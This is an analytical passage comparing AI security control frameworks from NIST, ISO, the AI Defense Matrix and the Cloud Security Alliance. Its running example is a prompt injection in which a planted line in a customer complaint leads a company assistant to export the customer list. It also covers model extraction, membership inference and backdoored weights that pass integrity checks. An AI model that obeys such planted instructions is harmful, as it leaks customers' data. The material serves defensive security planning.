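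An attacker can take information from a model without any of this. The attacker can send the CV model thousands of applications, record the scores, and train a copy that scores CVs in much the same way. Other series of queries can reveal whether a particular person's CV was in the training data. Each request is a legitimate use of the service, and the answers leave through its intended channel. The overlay's entry therefore covers information about a deployed model's algorithms, data structures and training data that leaves through ordinary use.

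For testing, NIST also suggests looking for places where an attacker could "seed" the model, meaning feed it some information in order to draw out more, since attackers who know more can extract more. The drafters note in the discussion that the frequency of these tests may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is, but they leave the frequency parameter itself blank.

CM-02 requires an organisation to keep an up-to-date record of how its system is configured. The overlay similarly extends that record to the model's architecture, data pipeline and settings. This matters because a minor change to a setting can significantly alter how a model behaves, according to the entry for CM-04, which covers analysing the impact of changes.

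None of the eleven entries changes a requirement. Ten change only the discussion, which an organisation can set aside, so an assessor who checks the requirement as written could presumably pass a company that ignored the AI guidance. Adopting the overlay could still add controls a company lacks, because six of the eleven, including SC-07(10), are not in the assumed baseline. The outline lists another 48 candidates, ranging from automatic voltage regulation to differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can infer about one person in a dataset.

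### ISO/IEC 42001 and its list of resources

ISO/IEC 27001 is the more familiar reference outside the United States and in much of private business within it. ISO/IEC (2022) released a final draft before the current edition. The standard sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation manages its security. Its annex has 93 controls, and outside auditors certify companies against the standard.

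The AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and adds that a control may not always have its intended effect. An organisation assesses its AI risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with the list in Annex A to check for omissions. It then writes a statement of applicability, giving its reason for including or excluding each control. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with its own AI Controls Matrix, counts 38 controls in Annex A, in nine areas.

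The area that comes closest to an asset list is A.4, on resources. Control A.4.2 requires the organisation to identify and document the resources its AI system needs at each stage of its life. Four further controls divide them up. With the guidance that the British consultancy AvISO reproduces, the customer assistant fits into them as follows:

| Control | Resources it covers | In the customer assistant |
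|---|---|---|
| A.4.3 Data | Data used at any stage | Training data, retrieval store |
| A.4.4 Tooling | Algorithms, models and tools | The model with its weights, and probably the orchestration software |
| A.4.5 System and computing | Hardware, storage, networks and their location | The servers, or the provider's cloud |
| A.4.6 Human | People with the necessary expertise | The developers and the staff who run it |

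The guidance also mentions "AI system components", a general category that would presumably include the system prompt. The agent's credentials have no entry of their own. The human resources in A.4.6 are people with skills, whereas the Users row of Yu's Cyber Defense Matrix also covers their identities, which attackers steal. OWASP's *General controls*, a guide from a non-profit community for software security, makes finer distinctions, listing model parameters (the weights), training data, and the data that a system adds to a model's input as separate new assets.

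ISO/IEC 42001 has coarse categories because it covers more than security. A company documents its resources to understand the system's risks and its effects on people and society, including the environmental impact of the hardware (A.4.5). Knowing which model the assistant uses and who supplied it also helps with security, but the company could complete A.4.4 without considering who might copy the weights.

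A table from NIST shows how thinly ISO/IEC 42001 covers security. It maps a late draft of the standard to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risks of all kinds. The framework's item on taking an inventory of AI systems corresponds closely to the standard's five resource entries. The item on evaluating security and resilience corresponds to seven scattered entries, none specifically about security, on subjects such as staff roles, impact assessments and the documentation of a system's design.

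This makes sense if a company uses ISO/IEC 42001 alongside ISO/IEC 27001, as its drafters evidently intended. The two share clause numbers, headings and core definitions, so a company can run one internal audit and one management review for both. In the AI Defense Matrix's *Framework Alignment*, Zeltser and Yu likewise rely on ISO/IEC 27001 for controls that are not specific to AI. But a company that uses both standards can still miss attacks on the model itself. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general, and its risk assessment will include prompt injection only if somebody at the company thinks of it.

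### ISO/IEC 27090 and threats to AI

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, after four years of work, to address this gap. The standard describes security threats specific to AI systems, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them. The subcommittee that wrote it also produces ISO/IEC 27001, while a separate subcommittee for AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The new standard provides information and contains no requirements for an auditor to check. A company would most naturally use it when assessing risks under ISO/IEC 27001, and record the controls it chooses in the statement of applicability.

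The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the specialist consultancy website ISO27001security. The threats include data and model poisoning, model theft, prompt injection, and evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that a model will misjudge. One annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to its assets, so a company can look up the attacks on an asset in its inventory. ISO/IEC 42001 offers no way to do this. OWASP says it contributed 70 pages to the standard.

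ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for focusing narrowly on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. The standard gives little attention to design flaws, bugs, power failures and malicious employees, though any of them can put a system out of action. NIST's candidate controls for the predictive overlay are broader, and include voltage regulators, which guard against the kind of accident that ISO/IEC 27090 mostly leaves out. ISO27001security also criticises the emphasis on detection, because some controls work whether or not anyone notices an attack, as disk encryption does on a stolen laptop.

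### Can a catalogue for ordinary software cover a model?

SP 800-53 dates from a time when people specified what each component should do and then tested whether it did. Nobody writes such a specification for a trained model. ISO/IEC notes in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 that using machine learning in place of "human-coded logic" changes how people develop, justify and deploy systems.

Two of the 48 candidate controls for the predictive overlay show the problem. SI-10(03) requires an organisation to verify that its system behaves predictably when it receives invalid input. A web form can reject a date that contains letters, but a CV padded with phrases that raise the model's score is still valid input, and no rule separates it from an honest CV. SA-17(03) requires a developer to write a formal specification of the system's security-relevant interfaces and to show, by proof where feasible,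 that the implementation matches it. A developer could do this for the software around the CV model, but not for the model's predictions of who will make a good employee.

One of the worked examples has a similar weakness. For SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as defenders detect SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in a form field. The comparison works for the model that predicts machine failures, because database commands have a strict grammar and a sensor reading should only be a number. But if the model that screens CVs is a language model, any sentence in a CV might act as an instruction, and a filter has no grammar to check it against.

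NIST has conceded a related point about incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST workshop report that says response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The report does not discuss the control catalogue, but both are based on the same idea of how software fails.

NIST defends the overlays mainly on practical grounds. Its announcement of a webinar on the project says organisations "don't have to start from scratch" (NIST, 2025). Many already select, implement and assess SP 800-53 controls, and AI systems run on the same kind of infrastructure as everything else they protect. Pillitteri and Vassilev add that AI controls will be largely similar to those for other software, and that assessors can keep using their existing procedures. A separate AI catalogue would mean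 a second programme, with its own inventory, audits and budget, for systems that share servers and staff with those already covered.

This is a good argument for keeping one programme, but it gives little indication of whether a given control works on a model. In their illustration, Pillitteri and Vassilev list eleven controls against model poisoning, including restricted access, integrity checks and vetting of suppliers. These make tampering harder to do or easier to notice. But if the supplier's training data was already poisoned, the model file will contain the backdoor and still pass every integrity check, because nobody has altered the file since it was made.

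NIST can still add to its existing catalogue, SP 800-53, and in its January outline it invites suggestions for missing controls. The nearest thing to a new control so far is the entry for SA-15(01), on quality metrics. Under this entry, an organisation sets acceptable levels of resilience against known types of attack, measures the model against them, and does not deploy a model that falls short. Using a test score in place of the missing specification seems the right direction for a component that nobody can specify. But the score covers only the attacks that the testers thought to try, and the organisation that wants to deploy the model also sets the pass mark.

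## The AI Defense Matrix

Zeltser and Yu's AI Defense Matrix is a grid with eight classes of AI asset as rows and the six functions of CSF 2.0 as columns. Each of its 48 cells lists ways to perform one function for one class. NIST's Cyber AI Profile and its control overlays instead start from lists written for ordinary software, so the reader has to work out which part of an AI system each entry concerns.

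In an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Zeltser traces the project to the 2026 RSA Conference. After a day among the exhibitors, he could not tell which products matched the controls his own security programme needed. He and Yu agreed that products using AI to solve older security problems already had a place in the Cyber Defense Matrix, Yu's grid of ordinary assets, but that models, training data and agents needed their own grid. In NIST's terms, the new matrix covers Secure but not Defend or Thwart.

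### The eight rows

Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* gives the rows their current names and contents. In the table below, the second column shows the class of ordinary asset under which he and Yu group each row, and the last column shows where the parts of the customer assistant belong.

| Row | Ordinary class | What it covers | In the customer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Workload Platforms | Devices | Servers that train or run models, database platforms for retrieval, and the supply chain for loading models | The server, if the company runs its own model |
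| AI Coding and Orchestration Tools | Devices | AI coding tools and agent software, with their plugins, system prompts and settings | The orchestration software and the system prompt |
| AI-Generated Code | Applications | Code, tests and infrastructure settings that AI tools produce, including apps that skip the usual release checks | Any of the assistant's own code that a model wrote |
| AI Traffic | Networks | Paths for prompts, tool calls and model downloads, and the gateways on them | Requests between the assistant, the model provider and other software |
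| AI Model | Data | Weights, registries, model documentation, the AI bill of materials, and rented models | The model |
| Training Data | Data | Datasets for training, fine-tuning and continued learning | The provider's datasets, and any that the company adds |
| Runtime AI Data | Data | Prompts, retrieved documents, agent memory and past interactions | Staff questions, the retrieval store and saved notes |
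| AI Agent Identities | Users | Agents as account holders, with their keys, permissions and delegation chains | The assistant's credentials and its right to update records |

Two of these names are new since May 2026. *AI Orchestration Tools* became *AI Coding and Orchestration Tools*, adding programs that help developers write software to the row's title and description. The description now refers to tools "on user devices", so it is a little unclear where orchestration software on a server belongs. The table keeps it in the same row on the assumption that it belongs there, since system prompts remain in that row.

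The more important change was renaming *AI Gateways and Routers* to *AI Traffic*. Gateways inspect and block traffic, so the old name listed a control among the assets. A company without a gateway might have concluded that the row didn't apply to it, even if its staff were pasting documents into an unapproved chatbot every day. The row still includes gateways, their routing rules, and registries of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Yu's older grid is stricter and counts a router as a device.

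### Two rules for admitting a row

Zeltser and Yu give an asset class a row only if defending it requires AI-specific considerations, processes or tools. If an ordinary approach works well, or the defence mirrors that of a non-AI asset, the class belongs in the Cyber Defense Matrix. Their example is a server that runs a language model. An administrator who follows the usual advice for securing containers, the isolated packages in which servers run programs, would not check where the model file came from and could overlook whether programs that share a graphics processor can read each other's memory.

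Two qualifying assets share a row when the same team defends both with the same tools. If the team or the tools differ, Zeltser and Yu say the assets probably belong in separate rows.

The first rule excluded several candidates. An early version of the grid had a row for graphics processors and containers, which Zeltser and Yu replaced with AI-Workload Platforms because the raw hardware needs no special defence. They left people who use AI in the Users row of the older grid. They also rejected AI tools for the workforce, reasoning that the controls resemble those for ordinary laptops and online software. The new row title fits poorly with that decision, because most people would consider an AI coding tool a workforce tool.

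Applying the second rule to models takes a lot of judgement. An early version of the grid listed rented and self-run models separately, but Zeltser and Yu then merged them, explaining that the concerns about trust and the defenders' tools overlap enough. Their own account suggests less overlap. A company that runs a model protects the weights and scans the model's components. A company that rents one has to evaluate the provider and read the documentation, and it pins the version so that the provider cannot change the model's behaviour without notice. In many firms, engineers would do the first job and the purchasing department part of the second. A filter on the model's input could serve both kinds of model, but a company that has both would probably do well to split the row in its own copy.

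Prompts have no separate row. User prompts fall under Runtime AI Data, and system prompts fall under AI Coding and Orchestration Tools. This follows from the second rule, since developers write the system prompt and release it with the software, whereas user prompts arrive while the system is running and call for filters and monitoring. The model receives both in its input, however, so an injected instruction that arrives as runtime data can override the system prompt, which belongs to another row and perhaps another team.

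The AI Defense Matrix puts a model registry in the same row as the models it holds, but classifies downloads from the registry as traffic. It groups service accounts and keys with the agents that use them.

Zeltser and Yu split two rejected classes across several rows. They divide training pipelines among platforms, traffic and training data. They place AI built into rented software partly under orchestration tools and partly under agent identities, and treat the rest as a general risk of relying on suppliers. A company that buys a customer database with a built-in AI helper must therefore check at least two rows for it. Megas and colleagues warn that companies easily overlook this kind of AI.

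### Runtime AI Data, cell by cell

The planted line in the complaint form would reach the assistant through the material this row covers. The entries below paraphrase the AI Defense Matrix as it stood in May and June 2026.

| Function | Entry | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies on prompts, retrieval, memory and past interactions | Management decides which documents the assistant may search and how long it keeps notes. |
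| Identify | An inventory of retrieval sources and of places where the model could reveal too much | The team finds that complaints from the public go into the retrieval store. |
| Protect | Defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning, cleaning of retrieved text, and software that keeps sensitive content from leaving | A filter removes instructions from complaints before the model reads them. |
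| Detect | Monitoring for odd prompts, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), leaks of retrieved text and tampering with memory | An alert fires when the assistant starts to list every customer. |
| Respond | Ending the session and isolating the retrieval source | IT closes the employee's session and takes the complaints out of the search. |
| Recover | Restoring the retrieval database and indexing it again | IT rebuilds the store without the planted complaint. |

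The Identify cell matters here because once the team knows that outsiders can write to the retrieval store, it has a reason to filter complaints before anyone attacks. The Secure column of the Cyber AI Profile's asset rows contains no recommendation to look for data sources that outsiders can write to.

The two actions under Respond solve different problems. Closing the session stops the export in progress, but the complaint stays in the store and will affect the next employee who asks for a summary. Taking the complaints out of the search prevents that, but staff lose a feature they use.

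Recover is less complete. Like NIST in its backup row, Zeltser and Yu ask for clean copies of training data ("golden copies"), but they don't ask for clean backups of the retrieval store. Restoring a backup of that store made after the complaint arrived would bring the attack back. They also mention memory under Govern, Protect and Detect but have no entry for it under Respond or Recover. If the assistant saved a note based on the planted complaint, IT could follow both cells exactly and leave the note in place.

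The attack also involves other rows. The assistant's read access to the whole customer list falls under AI Agent Identities, where the Protect cell recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. Testing whether the assistant obeys injected instructions falls under AI Coding and Orchestration Tools. Even if three owners each manage one row well, someone still needs to coordinate their work.

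A cell may contain a category of control, an objective or a type of product. Zeltser and Yu ask users to mark each cell as covered, partial or absent, but they give no threshold for these marks. The Protect cell above has four items, and a company with one good prompt filter could reasonably mark it partial or, less reasonably, covered. By contrast, two auditors would agree on a percentage for disk encryption.

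Zeltser and Yu also suggest reading the progression from left to right as a sign of maturity. This fits poorly with NIST's view that the functions are not a sequence. Also, a small firm that can switch off its AI assistant within a minute is arguably better prepared than one that has a long policy but no way to do so.

### Generic cells and familiar assets

The first rule excludes assets that ordinary security handles well, yet three cells explicitly list ordinary security measures. For AI-Workload Platforms, the Respond entry is "Generic container IR" (incident response) and the Recover entry is "Generic platform restore". In the traffic row, the Recover entry is "Generic network failover", a switch to a backup connection. The only Protect entry for Training Data is access control, which is also an ordinary security measure, though it isn't labeled generic.

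In a study of the market for AI security products, Zeltser writes that AI-generated code is still code, training data is still data, and workload platforms are still infrastructure. Established vendors such as Snyk, BigID and Wiz extended their existing products to cover all three. By that description, three of the eight rows in the AI Defense Matrix are variants of assets already in the Cyber Defense Matrix.

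Zeltser and Yu would probably reply that the rule applies to a row as a whole, so one function that needs special treatment justifies the row, and the generic cells direct the reader to tools the company already owns. The training data row supports this reply well. Access control does not help when a dataset was poisoned before it arrived, and the Detect cell covers that problem. It also matters little who sells the product. A code scanner that checks for hallucinated dependencies (software libraries that a model made up) does something older scanners did not. The check is useful because an attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name.

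The reply is weaker for AI-generated code, because the same reasoning would justify including assets that Zeltser and Yu rejected. When they rejected workforce AI tools, they acknowledged that AI-aware versions of data-protection software exist. The product they cite to support the code row is an AI-aware version of an ordinary code scanner. In their crosswalk to NIST's draft, they also note that Megas and colleagues do not explicitly name AI-generated code.

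*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) gives a better argument for the row. It concedes that code is code whoever writes it, but points out that employees outside engineering now generate programs and often run them in places the company's scanners don't cover. This is a real gap, although it has more to do with who writes the code and where it runs than with its origin in a model, since the same scanners also miss a spreadsheet macro that an accountant writes by hand.

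The rule seems to be a matter of degree, so two careful people could draw the line in different places. NIST's phrase about standard practices has the same problem. A cell that reads "Generic container IR" is at least more helpful, since it identifies the ordinary practice the company should use.

### A catalogue of 239 products

Zeltser and Yu also use the grid to classify products that defend AI systems. They maintain a catalogue of these products with help from AI tools and community contributions, and it listed 239 when Zeltser analysed it in mid-2026. He counts coverage claims, each of which matches one product with one cell, so a product that both protects and monitors prompts adds two claims to the same row.

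| Row | Claims | Function | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime AI Data | 244 | Protect | 312 claims |
| AI Orchestration Tools (the old name) | 212 | Detect | 302 claims |
| AI Agent Identities | 142 | Identify | 202 claims |
| AI Model | 116 | Respond | 9 products |
| | | Recover | 2 products |

Almost half of the products in the grid cover the same cell, the protection of runtime data, while more than a quarter of the 48 cells have no products. Only 16 products cover just one cell.

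Zeltser explains the pattern with an idea that Yu developed for the Cyber Defense Matrix. Every security function needs people, process and technology, but in different proportions. Identify and Protect rely most on technology. Detect, Respond and Recover rely progressively less on technology and more on people, while the need for process stays roughly constant. A program can block a million suspicious prompts a day, but someone with authority has to decide whether to take the assistant offline during an incident and what to tell customers. There should therefore be fewer products towards the right of the grid.

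The catalogue matches this pattern for Respond and Recover. It fits less well for Identify, which has a third fewer claims than Detect even though Yu gives technology a larger role in Identify. The number of claims rises from Identify to Protect, barely changes at Detect and then falls sharply, although Zeltser describes the catalogue as a more pronounced version of Yu's gradient.

The collapse may come partly from how Zeltser and Yu built the catalogue. They searched specifically for response and recovery products and found mostly announcements, promised features, and general recovery tools with an AI label. The catalogue excludes general tools, but the grid recommends them for restoring a platform, so an empty cell there doesn't show whether companies can do the job. Govern has few products partly because the catalogue also leaves out general governance software. Zeltser also attributes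 the shortage to the human judgement that governance requires and to the youth of the field.

In a later buyer's guide, Zeltser lists some of the few products on the right of the grid, including tools that contain an agent by suspending its identity, a Rubrik product that reverses an agent's actions, and a Hirundo product that offers machine unlearning as a form of recovery. Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. If it worked reliably, it would address backdoors in the weights, which ordinary clean-up does not remove. For cells that no product covers, Zeltser advises companies to design a process and put a named person in charge of it.

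Counts of claims are a poor measure of protection. About a third of the claims concern capabilities that Zeltser and Yu class as secondary or adjacent to a product's main purpose, but the total gives them the same weight as core functions. The counts also don't measure sales or how often a filter stops a real attack, so a hundred mediocre prompt filters would make a cell look better defended than one excellent filter.

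Zeltser and Yu accept only products that are generally available or in public preview, and they use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources, as Zeltser explains in a piece on questions for buyers. Many of those sources will be the vendors' own pages, so the check can confirm that a feature exists without showing that it works.

The screening also depends on what a product protects. A tool that uses AI to monitor an ordinary network does not qualify, but the same kind of tool does if it monitors a server that runs models. This is a sensible way to separate AI security from marketing, but a familiar scanner can enter the catalogue because of what the customer uses it to scan.

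The market is changing quickly too. More than one in ten entries come from companies that have already been acquired. Zeltser cites Mike Privette's analysis of three years of funding, in which AI security accounted for 9 percent of cybersecurity deals and 3 percent of the money. Those figures include products that use AI for security, so the share for protecting AI must be smaller. Privette reads the figures as a sign that established vendors are absorbing the field, as happened with cloud security.

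### The survey

Zeltser wrote in the SANS article that he and Yu were not certain they had grouped the eight classes correctly. In a conference talk published by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, Yu called his older grid "absolutely wrong" as a model, because it cannot solve every security problem, but extraordinarily useful.

An anonymous survey opened in July 2026 to test the new matrix. GlobeNewswire's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026), the press release for the launch, said the answers would show whether the matrix reflects how practitioners work and would shape its next revision. The ten questions covered which AI assets an organisation treats as open to attack, which of them have at least one dedicated control, who decides, and where the controls come from.

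More than 300 people completed the survey, and Zeltser reported the results on 22 September. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came next, followed by controls organisations built themselves and, last, products made specifically for AI security.

Respondents were least likely to have dedicated controls for orchestration software, runtime data and agent identities, and they named the last two most often as their greatest worries. These three assets also have the most claims in the catalogue, so vendors are concentrated where customers have bought least. Vendors may be offering products before customers are ready to buy them, or customers may doubt that the products add enough to what they own. It is unclear from the published findings which explanation is right.

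AI-generated code showed the reverse pattern. Respondents reported having it more often than any other asset, but almost none named it as a main worry, even though fewer than half of the organisations that had it had a dedicated control for it. Zeltser suggests that people either trust their existing code scanners or have not thought much about the question. If the first explanation is right, the matrix's own rule gives little justification for including the code row.

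The chief information security officer or a central security team had primary responsibility for securing AI in fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not yet assigned it. The roughly forty respondents in this last group were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose security chief was responsible. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is plausible, but with so few people the difference is uncertain, and an organisation that has barely begun to use AI might well lack both an owner and controls.

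The sample is also self-selected. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser invited anyone whose work includes securing AI to take part and offered the findings in return. People who follow security blogs and want to compare themselves with their peers probably think about AI security more than most, so the gaps in an average company could be wider.

The survey gives little help on the question that prompted it. The rule groups assets by whether the same team defends them with the same tools, but the announced questions cover only who makes the decisions and where controls come from, not which team looks after each asset. A respondent could report having no control for orchestration software without revealing whether the people who would handle it also handle agent identities.

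### Commercial ties

The press release describes the matrix as vendor-neutral, and Zeltser and Yu publish it free under a licence that lets others adapt it. Both work in the industry it maps. Zeltser teaches for SANS, which sells security courses and whose AI guidelines are among the nine frameworks that he and Yu match with the matrix. Yu is on the faculty of IANS, a security research firm that hosted a webinar on the matrix in July 2026. He wrote *The Cyber Defense Matrix* (Yu, 2022), about the older grid, while he was head of security and research at JupiterOne, the security company that first published it. Knostic, a vendor of AI security products, offers Yu's book on that grid as a download on its *Cyber Defense Matrix book* page.

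The design of the AI Defense Matrix favours products in one respect. For every row, Zeltser and Yu name a category of tool that "anchors" it, such as AI gateways or software that manages the identities of agents. The product category helps to justify the row, and the row then gives vendors a place to list their products. Zeltser and Yu encourage vendors to treat cells with few products as opportunities. It is harder to justify a row for an asset that needs special care but no special product, such as the judgement of an employee who reviews an agent's actions.

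However, Zeltser advises buyers to check whether they already own a capability before paying for a new one, and to ask which AI asset a product protects. He also reported that dedicated AI security products came last among respondents' choices, a finding a vendor would have had little reason to advertise.

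## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The AI Defense Matrix can show a company where it lacks protection, but the company still has to choose controls and work out which ones its suppliers should provide. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, addresses both in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a spreadsheet of 247 "control objectives". For each one, the alliance describes what to do and which kinds of company should do it.

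Some of these objectives are specific controls, such as comparing the checksums of model files (short codes that change if anyone alters the file). Others are closer to outcomes, such as keeping the training pipeline secure.

### From cloud controls to AI controls

The alliance based the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) on its older Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), a catalogue of controls for cloud computing. The first version of the AICM had 243 control objectives, according to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025). Version 1.1 followed in June 2026. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes version 1.1 as a superset of CCM 4.1, so a company that already uses the cloud catalogue can extend that catalogue to AI.

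Both versions have 18 domains. Model Security, with 13 controls, is new, and the other 17 come from the CCM. Those 17 cover audit, application security, business continuity, change control, encryption, data centres, data and privacy, governance and risk, human resources, identity and access, interoperability, infrastructure, logging, incident management, the supply chain, threats and vulnerabilities, and endpoint devices. The alliance shortened the name of the infrastructure domain but made no other changes to it.

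The domain names don't reliably show where the AI controls are. Application and Interface Security, a domain from the CCM, includes controls on filtering a model's inputs (AIS-09) and outputs (AIS-10) and on setting boundaries for agents (AIS-11). Bregkou lists prompt injection and the protection of weights among the concerns of Model Security, but none of that domain's 13 controls is mainly about either, and the control on prompt injection (AIS-15) is in Application and Interface Security. Model Security includes checksums and digital signatures, which show whether a model has been altered but not whether it has been copied.

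### Five attributes for each control

Catteddu lists five attributes that the alliance records for every control:

- Type: specific to AI, specific to the cloud, or relevant to both.
- Ownership: which companies in the supply chain are responsible for it.
- Layer: physical, network, compute, storage, application or data.
- Lifecycle stage: preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery or retirement.
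- Threat: model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, model theft, service failure, insecure supply chains, insecure apps or plugins, denial of service, or loss of governance and compliance.

A company can use these categories to shorten the list, for instance by selecting the controls against data poisoning that apply during deployment. But the categories are broad, and training data, the retrieval store and an agent's memory would presumably all fall under the data layer. Prompt injection is not among the nine threats, so a reader has to guess whether it counts as model manipulation, an insecure app or something else.

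### Five roles

An owner in the AICM is a company in a particular role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles, and version 1.1 keeps them. The last column applies these roles to the customer assistant, assuming that the company rents its model and accesses it through another firm's AI platform.

| Role | What the company does | In the customer assistant |
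|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones | The firm that trained the model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Offers platforms that integrate and govern models | The firm that runs the AI platform |
| Application provider | Builds applications on top of models | The company's own development team |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The company, whose staff ask the questions |
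| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure | The firm that owns the servers |

The company therefore has two roles. It might have a third if it wrote its own orchestration software, although the definition seems aimed at firms that offer such software to others.

The alliance publishes separate guidelines for each role. For each control, they give a specification that is the same for every role, then any duties that several roles share, then the role's own duties. If a role has no duties under a control, the entry reads "Not Applicable". Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a review of the first version, compares this division of duties to the shared responsibility model of cloud computing, in which the provider secures some parts of a service and the customer secures the rest.

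For Model Security, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) divide the shared duties as follows.

| Control | Subject | Roles that share duties |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 | Security of the training pipeline | Model, cloud |
| MDS-02 | Scanning of model files | Model, application |
| MDS-03 | Model documentation | Model, application |
| MDS-04 | Minimum content of the documentation | None |
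| MDS-05 | Checking the documentation against the model | Model, orchestration, application |
| MDS-06 | Analysis of attacks on each model | Model, application |
| MDS-07 | Hardening the model against those attacks | None |
| MDS-08 | Checksums | Model, orchestration, application |
| MDS-09 | Digital signatures | Model, orchestration, application, cloud |
| MDS-10 | Monitoring of model performance | Model, application |
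| MDS-11 | Failure of the model or its servers | All five |
| MDS-12 | Risks of open models | Orchestration, application, customer |
| MDS-13 | Secure file formats | Orchestration, application |

Application providers share duties in ten of the 13 controls, more than any other role, which may surprise a company that expected its supplier to handle model security. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot carry out some of these duties. The alliance explains that responsibility for MDS-07 is not shared because hardening a model requires access to its weights. Comparing checksums under MDS-08 requires the model file, which a renting company does not have, but the alliance gives this duty to application providers whether they rent a model or run their own.

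The alliance marks MDS-12, which concerns models whose weights anyone can download, as not applicable to model providers. But a firm that downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and sells the result is a model provider under the alliance's definition, and it takes on the same risks as anyone else who starts from that model.

Some controls outside Model Security apply to all five roles. Under LOG-15, on input monitoring, each role should log the requests that reach a model. The assistant's prompts may contain customer details, so several companies could end up with copies of those details. The alliance asks for encryption, retention limits and anonymisation, but each extra log is another asset to protect.

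### One control through every role

MDS-13 requires companies to adopt secure formats for model files, because some formats can carry executable code.

The *model provider* should save its models in a secure format. The alliance gives the example of SafeTensors, which stores the weights without executable code. The provider also needs procedures for keeping models safe whenever its software writes or reads them.

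The *orchestrated service provider* and the *application provider* should each verify a model's format and check that the file contains no malicious code before loading it into a production system. In practice, whichever of them loads the file does the check. In the example, that is the firm that runs the AI platform, so the company's developers have nothing to check. If the company later downloads an open model and runs it on a rented server, it will have to do the check itself.

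The *cloud service provider* has no responsibility under MDS-13, although malicious code in a model file would run on its machines. Its most closely related duty, shared with the three other providers under MDS-09, is to verify signatures when a model changes hands or moves between locations.

The *AI customer* has no share either, but it does share responsibility for MDS-12. If its supplier uses an open model, the customer should therefore help monitor that model for new vulnerabilities. A customer that only sees a chat window would first have to find out which model the supplier uses.

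MDS-13 is one of the clearer controls, because a company can check a file's format by looking at it. But it does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, since a poisoned model can also be stored in a secure format. The alliance relies on scanning to find such backdoors. Under MDS-02, model providers should scan a model after training to make sure the training data did not introduce an attack, and keep the result as the record of a clean state. They should also find out which attacks scanners can detect. If the model contains a backdoor that the scanner cannot recognise, the record will be wrong, and a team that later rolls back to the "clean" version will restore the backdoor.

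### STAR for AI

The alliance also runs STAR for AI, an assurance scheme through which companies can show customers how their AI services measure up to the AICM. The results go into a public registry. STAR, which stands for Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk, is the alliance's existing programme for cloud services.

At Level 1, a company assesses itself by answering a questionnaire, which has 320 questions in version 1.1. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* also describes an automated check of the answers, called Valid-AI-ted, which earns the company a badge. Neither option involves an outside auditor. An automated check can presumably catch vague or incomplete answers but not false ones.

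Level 2 adds an independent assessment. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it when the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened it on 20 November 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* shows that this first version required the questionnaire and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. Companies can now also start from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 audit report, which many service companies already give their customers. These options suit a company that mainly wants to demonstrate security.

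The Cloud Security Alliance plans to extend the AICM and STAR for AI with a Catastrophic Risk Annex, which it is introducing in four phases between June 2026 and December 2027. The annex covers scenarios such as the loss of human oversight and focuses on what assessors can test in production.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), an auditor checks secure development (AIS-04) by first interviewing the people responsible for the control and reading the company's policies, which must name an accountable official. The auditor then obtains a list of all the models the company built or changed during the audit period, and compares it with training logs and deployment records to find any that are missing. From that list, the auditor picks a sample and looks for evidence that each model went through adversarial tests, privacy evaluations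 and bias assessments before release.

Comparing the list with the logs is the most valuable step, because a company can leave a model off a list more easily than it can hide the computing jobs that trained it. The guidelines are weaker on results. For MDS-06, the auditor verifies that the company analyses attacks on each model, simulates the most serious ones and uses the findings to improve its controls. The alliance sets no minimum score, so a company whose model fails many of the tests could still pass the audit if it documents the failures and acts on them. The alliance tells auditors to use their professional judgement, so two auditors could well disagree about how much action is enough.

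Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, an auditor confirms that the customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits but also has its own use of AI assessed, including how it configures the services it buys.

### Finding an unprotected asset

The main objection to using the AICM on its own is that a company could complete all 247 rows and still not know which of its AI assets lack protection. Each row describes a control, and the domains group controls by subject rather than by asset.

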